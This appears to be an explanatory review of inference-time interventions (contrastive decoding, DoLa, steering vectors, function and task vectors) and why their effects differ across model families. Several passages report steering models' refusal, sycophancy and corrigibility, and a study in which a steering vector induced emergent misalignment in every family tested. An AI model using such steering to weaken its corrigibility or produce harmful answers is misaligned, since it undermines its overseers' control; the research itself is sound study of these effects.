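# Why inference-time behavior interventions transfer inconsistently across model families

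## How inference-time interventions work and what transfer means

An inference-time intervention changes how a language model behaves while it is running, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It alters either the intermediate values the model computes or the rule for choosing the next word. The appeal is mostly practical because such a method needs no retraining and little data, and a developer can switch it off. Researchers have tried using it to reduce false answers, toxic language, flattery, and descriptions of objects that are not in the picture.

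Most inference-time interventions use either contrastive decoding, which adjusts the scores of candidate words at the end of the computation, or activation steering, which changes the model's internal vectors partway through. Methods of both kinds have shown good results on the models their inventors tested, then had no effect or done harm on others. Researchers usually compare results across model families, which are groups of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, mostly with 1 to 72 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internals to edit them.

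### From text to the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, turns each token into a long vector and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 entries. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer does not replace it. The layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write the step at layer $k$ as

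$$x' = x_k + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x_k)), \qquad x_{k+1} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x')).$$

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small conventional neural network, works on each position separately. Norm rescales the vector before it enters each of them. Steering relies on every step being an addition, because a vector added at layer 13 is then still present at layer 14 and beyond, unless a later layer cancels it.

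After the last layer, a matrix called the vocabulary head converts the residual stream into one raw score for every token the model knows. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities.

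A decoding method then picks the next token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.001 comes up about once in a thousand draws. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again for the next one.

### Contrastive decoding

Both ways of picking have a known weakness in long texts: searching for the most probable text makes a model repeat itself, and sampling lets it wander off the topic. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that small models have these faults worse than large ones. So they ran two models on the same text, a large "expert" and a small "amateur", and preferred the tokens whose probability rose most from amateur to expert. For a token $x$ the score is

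$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{amateur}}(x)} & \text{if } p_{\text{expert}}(x) \ge c \cdot \max_w p_{\text{expert}}(w), \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The condition on the first line is the plausibility constraint, which excludes every token whose probability under the expert is less than $c$ times the top token's. Li and colleagues set $c$ to 0.1 throughout.

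A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show why the constraint has to be there.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Log of ratio | At least 0.05 under the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | −0.18 | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.10 | yes |
| C | 0.199 | 0.29999 | 0.66 | −0.41 | yes |
| D | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.61 | no |

Greedy decoding on the expert alone picks A. The bare log ratio picks D because the amateur gives it a probability a hundred times lower than the expert does, although both probabilities are close to zero. With $c = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.05, a tenth of the expert's highest probability of 0.50. This excludes D and leaves B with the highest log ratio, 1.10. In a real example from Li and colleagues, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had the highest contrast even though the expert gave it a probability of about three in a billion.

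The constraint also prevents the opposite mistake. After the fragment "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the contrast is close to zero and a bad token could score higher. But the other tokens share the remaining probability of about 0.01, so none can reach the cutoff of 0.099, and "orn" is the only candidate left. Contrastive decoding can therefore change the output only where at least two tokens pass the expert's cutoff, and how often that happens depends on the model.

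The original score has no dial for how hard to push. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, supplied one by working directly on the logits. Writing $s_e$ and $s_a$ for the logits of expert and amateur, they used

$$(1+\beta)\,s_e - \beta\,s_a \;=\; s_e + \beta\,(s_e - s_a),$$

which is the expert's own score plus $\beta$ times the contrast. In terms of probabilities, each token gets a weight proportional to $p_e\,(p_e/p_a)^\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary decoding, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it approaches the formula of Li and colleagues.

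In the four-token example, $\beta = 0.25$ gives A a weight of 0.478 and B a weight of 0.395, so A still wins. At $\beta = 0.5$ the weights are 0.456 and 0.520, and B wins. The switch comes near $\beta = 0.4$. Nothing about the two models changed in between, only the setting. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the Greek letters. "α = 0.1" is the plausibility cutoff in some of them, while in others α is the strength.)

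Li and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's OPT (6.7 and 13 billion), using the smallest model in each family as the amateur. O'Brien and Lewis tested it on the first LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. They ran one short test outside that family, on Google's FLAN-T5, where accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K went from 16.4% to at most 17.4%.

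### Making an amateur out of the same model

A smaller model from the same family with the same vocabulary is not always available, and running a second model is inconvenient, so later variants use a weakened version of the expert as the amateur.

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for decoding by contrasting layers, uses an earlier layer of the model itself as the amateur. It applies the vocabulary head to the residual stream at that layer to get provisional next-token probabilities, then subtracts their logarithms from those of the final probabilities. In the paper's example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is about equally probable at every layer, while the correct "Olympia" becomes more probable only in the upper layers, so the contrast favors "Olympia". For each token, DoLa picks the amateur from a set of candidate layers, choosing the one whose probabilities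 differ most from the final layer's, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The same plausibility constraint applies, with a cutoff of 0.1 on the final layer's probabilities.

Chuang and colleagues based the design on an observation about LLaMA-7B. The model's predictions kept changing into its last few layers when the next token was a name or a date, but settled by the middle layers when it was a word like "was" or "the". They then tested the method on four LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods. All four models belong to one family, so whether facts also emerge late in other families has to be tested. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) later found little or no gain from the method on most of the other models it tested.

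For models that take images, the weaker run can use a degraded image. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) run the same model on the original image and on a copy with random noise added. When the image shows a black banana, increasing the noise makes the answer "black" less likely and makes "yellow" and "green", the usual colors of bananas in text, more likely. Subtracting the noisy run is meant to remove this bias and leave the answer based on the image. The team tested the method on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes two alternatives to adding noise, which are removing the image entirely and having an image editor alter it on instruction.

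Contrastive decoding works the same way for audio. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (Hsu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the model's logits with and without the recording. *TAD* (2026) uses a silent clip of equal length instead of removing the recording. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares four amateurs: no audio, noisy audio, an added instruction to ignore the audio, and an earlier layer as in DoLa.

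These methods use nearly the same arithmetic but differ in their assumptions about how the model goes wrong. Those assumptions matter because subtraction can only remove a mistake that the amateur model makes more strongly than the expert does.

### Steering vectors

Activation steering edits the residual stream rather than the choice of token. An early version, Activation Addition, needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer for each, and took the difference. When they added a multiple of that difference as the model continued "I hate you because", it produced a declaration of affection. They worked with GPT-2-XL, OPT and LLaMA-3.

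One pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, starts from multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which shows the behavior of interest. Each question goes through the model twice, once ending in the letter of the option that shows the behavior and once ending in the other letter. At a chosen layer $L$, and at the position of that letter, one records the residual stream $a_L$ both times. The steering vector is the mean difference over the dataset $D$:

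$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D} \big[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\big],$$

where $p$ is the question and $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the two letters. The question is identical in both runs, so whatever it contributes should largely cancel. If the behavior sits behind "A" as often as behind "B", the letters should cancel too.

To steer, one replaces the residual stream $h$ at that layer with

$$h + \alpha v,$$

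where a positive $\alpha$ should produce more of the behavior and a negative $\alpha$ less.

Suppose a residual stream had just two entries. One question gives (3, 1) with the behavior and (1, 1) without it, a difference of (2, 0). Another gives (5, 2) and (1, 4), a difference of (4, −2). The mean of the two differences is $v$ = (3, −1). If a new text has $h$ = (2, 2), steering at $\alpha = 0.5$ moves $h$ to (3.5, 1.5).

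Directional ablation uses the same vector for a different operation. It removes whatever part of $h$ already lies along the direction. With $\hat v$ for $v$ scaled to length one, the rule is

$$h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

This takes (2, 2) to (0.8, 2.4), which has no component along $v$. An input like (1, 3) has no such component to begin with, so ablation leaves it unchanged, whereas addition moves it by the same (1.5, −0.5) as any other input. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ is therefore different from ablation, because it can turn a positive component along $v$ negative instead of just removing it.

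Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behavior, and removing it tests whether the behavior depends on it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did both with a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Adding it in the negative direction made the continuation of a positive film review more negative. Removing it eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy in classifying reviews. A direction usually has to be removed at every layer, since later layers can write it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction at all 80 layers of a model, and the behavior under study fell from 21 of 50 answers to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead changed the wording of most answers but not the behavior.

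Panickssery and colleagues first tested CAA on a single model family. They steered the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat on seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction by the developers). They tried every layer and found the strongest effect around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger. The layer and the steering strength, which is the multiplier on the vector, together form the intervention's operating point. In the 13-billion model, multipliers of −1, 0 and +1 gave the corrigible answer average probabilities of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. The sycophantic answer had average probabilities of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector did not raise sycophancy on that test. Larger multipliers made the free-form text visibly worse.

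In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measure how a steering vector's effect changes with its multiplier. They take the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the opposite answer, measure this difference at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and fit a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. A negative slope means that the vector moves the model away from the behavior.

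### Calibration and answer bias

Two easily confused properties of the unmodified model, confidence calibration and answer bias, often appear in explanations of why a method works on one model and not on another. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. A model that gives its chosen answer a probability of 80% on each of a thousand questions is well calibrated on those questions if it gets about 800 of them right. Answer bias is a tendency to favor one answer, such as "Yes", whatever the question. The audio models that *TAD* targets have this bias. When asked about a sound that is not in the recording, they tend to say it is there.

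Good calibration doesn't imply low answer bias, or vice versa. On a test where "Yes" is correct exactly half the time, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 50.1% on every question will answer "Yes" to all of them under greedy decoding. It is nearly perfectly calibrated because it gets half right, but its answer bias is total. A model that is always 99% sure, is right 70% of the time, and splits its errors evenly between false "Yes" and false "No" has no answer bias but is poorly calibrated.

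Tan and colleagues balanced "A" against "B" and "Yes" against "No" in the data for their steering vectors, but still found the models easier to steer toward one answer in each pair. This bias is in how far steering moves each answer's probability, so correcting the starting probabilities would not remove it.

### What it means for a method to transfer

"The method transfers to other models" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always make clear which one they tested.

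The most lenient test of transfer is to repeat the whole procedure on the new model. The experimenter computes a new vector or builds a new amateur model, then searches again for good settings. Tan and colleagues did this with CAA on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and selected layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen. Da Silva and colleagues did it for three methods on up to 36 models. If an intervention still fails, the search may have missed a good setting, but more likely the procedure depends on something the new model lacks.

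A stricter test of transfer is to reuse the same settings, such as layer and strength, on a new model. Lin and colleagues used the same contrast strengths for Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 to compare the methods fairly, but those strengths may not suit all three models equally well. O'Brien and Lewis's LLaMA results show that the choice of strength can matter even within one family. At $\beta = 1$, contrastive decoding raised GSM8K accuracy from 35.2% to 42.0% for the 30-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 51.0% to 44.6% for the 65-billion-parameter model. At $\beta = 0.25$, the larger model gained nearly seven points. Someone who had tested only $\beta = 1$ would have concluded that contrastive decoding does not transfer from the smaller model to the larger one. With steering vectors, the residual stream also differs in magnitude between models, so the same multiplier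 may be a relatively larger change in one model than in another.

Then there is moving the vector itself. Between two versions of one model this can be as simple as copying. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors on the Llama 2 7B base model, before its chat training, and added them to the chat model, where they worked well, especially between layers 10 and 15. Between models of different width, copying is impossible, because a list of 2,000 numbers cannot be added to a list of 4,000. And even at equal width, the same position in the list has no reason to mean the same thing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) bridges the gap with a fitted map. One runs both models on the same neutral text and finds the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that best predict the activations of model B from those of model A:

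$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

If $h_A$ shifts by $\alpha v$, the prediction for $h_B$ shifts by $\alpha M v$. The offset cancels, so $Mv$ is the vector to add in model B. Since the map is fitted without examples of the behavior, the moved vector can work only to the extent that the map aligns the directions along which the two models encode that behavior.

Transfer within a model family has worked fairly well. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transferred vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model, and in most cases the effect followed the same trend as the original vector's. *VERS* (2026) transferred a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to larger ones, up to 235 billion parameters, and at every size it shortened the model's reasoning and reduced passages of self-doubt. Only the direction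 transferred, not its strength, because *VERS* rescales the mapped vector to length one and tunes the multiplier separately for each model. All the Qwen3 models also share a tokenizer, which makes it easy to match their activations token by token. Transfer from Qwen to Llama would not have that advantage.

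## Replications of published methods on many models

Da Silva and colleagues gave three published methods the most lenient test of transfer by searching for good settings separately on each model. They tested DoLa on 10 models from seven families. They tested function vectors and task vectors, which replace the worked examples in a prompt with an edit to the model's internal values, on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The original papers had each covered only a few models. Many of the new models did not improve, and some got worse.

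### DoLa on ten models

Da Silva and colleagues repeated Chuang and colleagues' DoLa test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model and added Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Qwen 2 (7B and 72B), Pythia 6.9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR, a benchmark in which the model must assign a higher probability to the true continuation of a text than to several false ones.

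In both tests, the model only scores the answers provided and doesn't write its own. TruthfulQA's MC1 is the share of questions on which the one correct answer scores highest. MC2 allows several correct answers and measures the share of the total probability that the model assigns to them.

The team tuned both of DoLa's settings, the candidate layers for the amateur and the plausibility cutoff. For the smaller models they tried the lower half of the layers, the middle half, the upper half, and all of them. For the larger models they tried each quarter. They then tried six cutoffs from 0 to 0.9 with the best set of layers. They report results for the combination that scored highest on the benchmark itself, which slightly overstates DoLa's performance.

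They also had to correct the scoring. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Ordinary log probabilities are never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the sum. Chuang and colleagues had instead added up the raw contrast values without first applying a softmax. Those values were positive, so each extra token raised the score. For example, a three-token answer with a contrast of 1.0 at each token scores 3.0, while a six-token answer with 0.6 at each scores 3.6. The longer answer scores higher even though each of its tokens has a weaker contrast. This sometimes helps on TruthfulQA, because the correct answer is sometimes the longest.

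On Llama 1, DoLa's published MC2 score was 64%, compared with 41% without DoLa. Correct scoring lowered the DoLa score to 52%, so the gain fell from 23 points to 11. The 6-point gain on MC1 remained.

Da Silva and colleagues ran a control to test how much the length bias alone can affect scores. They took the models without DoLa, made all the logits positive, added 20 to each, and skipped the softmax. The added constant contains no information about which answer is true, but this change raised Llama 1's MC2 score to 61.5%, nearly the 61.8% that uncorrected DoLa scored in their rerun. It also raised OLMo's MC1 score from 25% to 34%, a larger gain than correctly scored DoLa produced on any of the ten models.

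The faulty scoring would also have made DoLa look as if it transferred. Under that scoring, DoLa appears to raise MC2 by 14 to 22 points on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, but with correct scoring MC2 changes by half a point or less on all four.

These are the corrected results for five of the models, in percent, without DoLa and then with it:

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR | Result |
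|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 | gain |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 | gain on one test, loss on the other |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 | no change |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 | loss |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 | loss on one test |

The two-point MC1 drop for Qwen 2 7B is weak evidence of harm, because it amounts to about 16 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. The 17-point MC2 drop for Qwen 2 72B comes partly from choosing the settings by MC1. With the same layers and a cutoff of 0.1, MC2 was 60%, still below the 63% the model reached without DoLa.

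Even Llama 1's MC1 gain appeared only at a cutoff of 0, which switches off the plausibility constraint. At the usual cutoff of 0.1, the model scored 25.5% with DoLa and 25.7% without it. Dropping the constraint is harmless when the model only scores answers it is given. When the model generates text, dropping it would let in the nonsense tokens it is meant to exclude, so the multiple-choice gain may not carry over.

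DoLa's results also depended on the choice of layers. On FACTOR, Llama 1 scored 62.5% with amateurs from the lower half of the layers and 53.7% with amateurs from the upper half, which is below its unmodified score. On TruthfulQA, the upper half was best. For Qwen 2 72B on FACTOR at a cutoff of 0.1, the best quarter of the layers nearly matched the unmodified model, and the worst quarter scored about 20 points below it.

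### Right and wrong answers rise at the same layer

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa's assumption that facts emerge gradually by applying the vocabulary head at every layer and tracking the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. Both probabilities stayed low through most of the model and then rose sharply at the same layer.

A little algebra shows why this is a problem. Write $q_L$ for the final layer's probabilities and $q_P$ for those of the early layer that DoLa subtracts. For a right answer $r$ and a wrong answer $w$, each one token long, DoLa's preference for the right one is

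$$\mathrm{score}(r) - \mathrm{score}(w) = \log\frac{q_L(r)}{q_L(w)} - \log\frac{q_P(r)}{q_P(w)}.$$

The first term is the model's preference without DoLa, and DoLa adds only the second. If the early layer gives the two answers equal probability, the second term is zero and the ranking does not change.

DoLa ranks answers by how much their probability rises from an early layer to the final one. When the final layer favors the wrong answer, DoLa can reverse the order only if the early layer already favored that answer too. For example, the final layer might give the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.35. If the early layer gave both 0.0001, their probabilities have risen by factors of 3,000 and 3,500, and the wrong answer still ranks first. If the early layer instead gave the wrong answer 0.001, its factor drops to 350 and the right answer ranks first.

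This explains the null results better than the others. DoLa uses the ratio of two probabilities, which can differ tenfold even when both look like zero on a graph. The second term may therefore be large but unrelated to the truth, which would explain losses as well as null results. Da Silva and colleagues describe the same simultaneous rise for Llama 1 and Pythia, so the pattern doesn't explain why those two models improved. They also measured how strongly the residual stream resists what each layer adds to it. This resistance began at different depths in different models, and these depths seemed to match those where the answers' probabilities rose.

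*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a later failure. It tested DoLa on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, and found no increase in the share of problems that at least one of 16 attempts solved. DoLa relies on knowledge growing steadily from layer to layer, but the paper points out that this model's uncertainty about the next token fell sharply in the early layers, then rose and fluctuated, and settled only near the end. However, the three other decoding methods in the comparison, including the paper's own, also failed to raise this score on QwQ-32B, so the problem was probably not specific to DoLa.

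### Function vectors and task vectors

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Germany: Berlin, France: Paris, Japan:", it will usually continue with "Tokyo". A prompt with five such examples is called five-shot. Function vectors and task vectors are both meant to capture the examples' effect on the model and reproduce it on a prompt without examples.

Task vectors are the simpler of the two methods. Researchers run the model on a prompt with examples and record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the answer. They then run it on a new question without examples and overwrite the residual stream at the same layer, again at the last token before the answer, with the recorded vector.

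Function vectors are built from attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step in each layer. The method first averages each head's output over many prompts for the task. To find the heads that matter, it gives the model scrambled examples that no longer show the task, inserts one head's average output, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs $\bar a_j$ of the $n$ best heads, and the method adds it to the residual stream $h$ with a strength $\lambda$:

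$$v = \sum_{j \in \text{top } n} \bar a_j, \qquad h' = h + \lambda v.$$

Da Silva and colleagues chose 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. For each model and task, they measured how much of the five-shot accuracy the vector recovered with no examples in the prompt. They tried task vectors at every layer. For function vectors, they also tried eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64.

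| Share of five-shot accuracy recovered | Function vectors, original settings | Function vectors, full search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 50% | 47% of pairs | 76% | 69% |
| at least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| all of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The full search more than doubled the share of pairs that recovered 90%, so a good part of the apparent failure to transfer came from using one model's settings on another. Even after the search, nearly half the pairs fell short of 90%, and about a quarter fell short of 50%. These figures probably overstate recovery. For a 32-layer model with 1,024 heads, the search covers 2,048 combinations, and the team kept the best result on only 50 test words, so some of those best results must be luck.

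The models also differed in how widely the task seemed to be spread across attention heads. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model studied most in the original work on function vectors, came close to its best result on the capitals task with 2 of its 448 heads. On the same task, Mistral-v0.3 7B needed 128 of its 1,024 heads before the vector worked at all, and it kept improving up to 512. Because that is half of the model's heads, the result is little evidence that a few heads hold the task.

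Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters but failed on many tasks in Qwen 2 7B. Function vectors did especially badly on Gemma 2 27B. Post-training helped function vectors on average and tended to hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in layer counts, head counts, vocabulary sizes or the other design features they examined. They suspected the training recipes were responsible but couldn't test that conclusively.

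### Newer model families

More recent work has tested function vectors and task vectors on Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Task vectors worked on most of their 14 simple tasks in both families. Two tasks that required counting, such as finding how many of three words are colors, were hard in both. Translating from English to French and picking the first of five words were hard only in Qwen3.

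Li, Campbell and colleagues got function vectors to work on Qwen3 but could not get them to work on Gemma 3 at all. They suspect that a vector of ordinary size may be too small to have an effect on Gemma 3 because of how the model normalizes its internal values and because its residual stream grows across layers. If so, a larger multiplier might fix the problem, but they leave this open. Until someone tries it, the failure on Gemma 3 could be due to the method or just its settings.

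Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, compared several methods of this kind on 12 classification benchmarks. These are average accuracies in percent for three of the models:

| Model | No examples | Function vectors | Task vectors | Linear task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.5 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 82.2 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 85.9 |
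| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 61.0 | 56.9 | 66.0 | 64.3 |

Function vectors helped Gemma and hurt Qwen, while task vectors did the reverse. Testing only one of these models would not have shown which method was better overall.

On average, function vectors appear to do nothing for Llama-3.2-3B, but they raised its accuracy at classifying questions by 19 points and lowered its accuracy at recognizing paraphrases by 14. On Qwen3.5 they cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 49.0% to 26.6%. The settings may explain part of this, because Woo and colleagues followed each original paper's experimental details, and function vectors do much worse at their original settings than after a full search. The gain on Gemma 2 27B seems to conflict with Da Silva and colleagues' poor result for that model, although one team used the instruction-tuned version on classification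 and the other used the base version on word tasks.

Linear task vectors, a newer variant, were far more consistent, with average gains of 3.1, 3.7 and 3.3 points across the three models. This is a small sample, but it suggests that at least some of the inconsistency comes from particular methods rather than from replacing examples with a vector in general.

### Steering vectors rank behaviors similarly across models

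Tan and colleagues concluded that how well a steering vector works depends mostly on the dataset and not on the model, which seems to contradict Da Silva and colleagues' conclusion. Tan's team applied CAA to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets. Most covered a single trait, such as narcissism, interest in science, or willingness to accept a new goal.

They then ranked the datasets by steerability in each model and compared the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.77. It was 0.59 when extra instructions in the prompt pushed the model toward or away from the behavior. In a follow-up with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b, the rankings again correlated highly for every pair of models, so a behavior that is hard to steer in one of these models tends to be hard to steer in the others.

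That result holds for averages over many questions, but the same paper found that single questions behave much less predictably. Steerability varied widely between questions for every behavior. In several datasets, adding the vector made the target answer less likely for almost half the questions. The effects formed a single cluster around a clearly positive value for one kind of corrigibility, but they split into two clusters for preferring a smaller reward now over a larger one later, so the average for that preference describes neither cluster.

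Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the datasets with the worst results and found that the best layer was the same for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain those results. The models also respond unevenly to answers labeled "A" or "B", or worded "Yes" or "No", which explains much of the variation in some datasets but little in others.

The variation in a vector's effect within a dataset was less strongly correlated between the two models than its average effect was, with a correlation of only 0.47. Results from Llama are therefore less useful for predicting whether a vector will be erratic in Qwen than for predicting whether it will be weak.

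### Whether the two findings conflict

A high correlation between two models' steerability rankings doesn't show that steering works equally well in both, because it doesn't measure how strong the effects are. Suppose five behaviors have steerabilities of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and −0.1 in one model and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in another. The rankings are identical, so the correlation is 1. But if steering is useful only when steerability is above 0.5, it works for four behaviors in the first model and none in the second. A developer who needs the method to work would call that a failure to transfer, even though Tan and colleagues' measure would show complete agreement.

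The measures also differ in how demanding they are. Steerability can be positive after a small push in the right direction, even if the model never changes its answer. Da Silva and colleagues counted a success with function and task vectors only when the right word became the model's top prediction.

The papers also tested different methods on different things, so there is no reason to expect one success rate to cover all of them. CAA is meant to shift a tendency the model already has, function and task vectors have to supply a whole task, and DoLa uses no vector.

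Still, the evidence is too weak to support "mostly a property of the dataset." A rank correlation of 0.77 means that the two rankings share about 60% of their variance, so the model could still have a substantial effect. Llama's ranking was also more stable than Qwen's when the prompt changed, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.69 respectively.

Replications of other methods suggest that results depend on both the task and the model. The task explains why function vectors worked poorly for translating out of English in many of the models Da Silva and colleagues tested, and why task vectors worked poorly for counting in both Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Function vectors had opposite results on Gemma 2 and Qwen3.5 across the same 12 benchmarks, so the model or its settings must be responsible for that difference.

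An intervention's effect can also vary greatly by task within a single model family. O'Brien and Lewis found that contrastive decoding at one fixed strength raised the 30-billion-parameter Llama 1's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 8 points but lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by nearly 4. Contrastive decoding also lowered the 65-billion-parameter model's scores by about 2 points on each of two tests of factual recall.

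### Interventions that agreed across families

Some interventions have had the same kind of effect in every family tested. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied a harmful one. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The paper derived a steering vector from such training and applied it to Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In every model, steering produced more misalignment than the insecure-code training on both of the paper's benchmarks. The steered answers also contained fewer traces of code, though the size of the reduction varied between models.

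In other cases, a rule for finding the right layer carries over between models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) predicts where steering will work by scoring each layer on how well the vocabulary head can decode a concept from it. On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the score stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers and then rose sharply, much like the late rise that Da Silva and colleagues saw. Higher scores correlated with stronger steering in all 12 combinations of model and concept type, with coefficients between 0.66 and 0.93.

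The paper also tried to change answers about London into answers about Paris. This worked at layer 22 but not layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B, and at layer 13 but not layer 8 in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. Reusing OLMo's layer 13 on Gemma would have made the method look ineffective, but the layer-selection rule picked a layer that worked in each model.

Results can also agree across families almost automatically because of how the effect is measured. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) studied whether models read "some pets" as implying "not all pets". Cho edited copies of the activations, without feeding them back into the model, and measured whether the edited vector for the "some" sentence had become more similar to the vector for "not all" than to the one for "all". Steering had a clear statistical effect in the "not all" direction in LLaMA3, Qwen2, Gemma2 and OLMo. But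 the edit moves the "some" vector along the average difference between the other two, so some shift of this kind is almost bound to appear in any model. The result is therefore little evidence of what the models would write.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, ran a more informative test because they included a random direction for comparison. They used questions, such as who heads a company, for which the model prefers a former officeholder when the prompt has no date but names the current one when it does. Their steering vector was the average change in the residual stream when the date is present. They added this vector on questions without a date and counted how often the model switched to preferring the newer name. They tuned the strength separately for each model and gave the random direction the same length as the steering vector.

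| Model | Steering vector | Random direction | Date in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 25.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.7% | 17.7% | 78.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 29.3% | 24.1% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 31.2% | 80.5% |

The vector beat the random direction in all four models, across three families, but the size of the effect varied. The margin was 44 points for the larger Qwen model, 7 for Llama and 5 for Mistral. In Llama and Mistral, a push of the same size in any direction would have produced most of the apparent success. Without the random-direction control, the four results would have looked much more alike.

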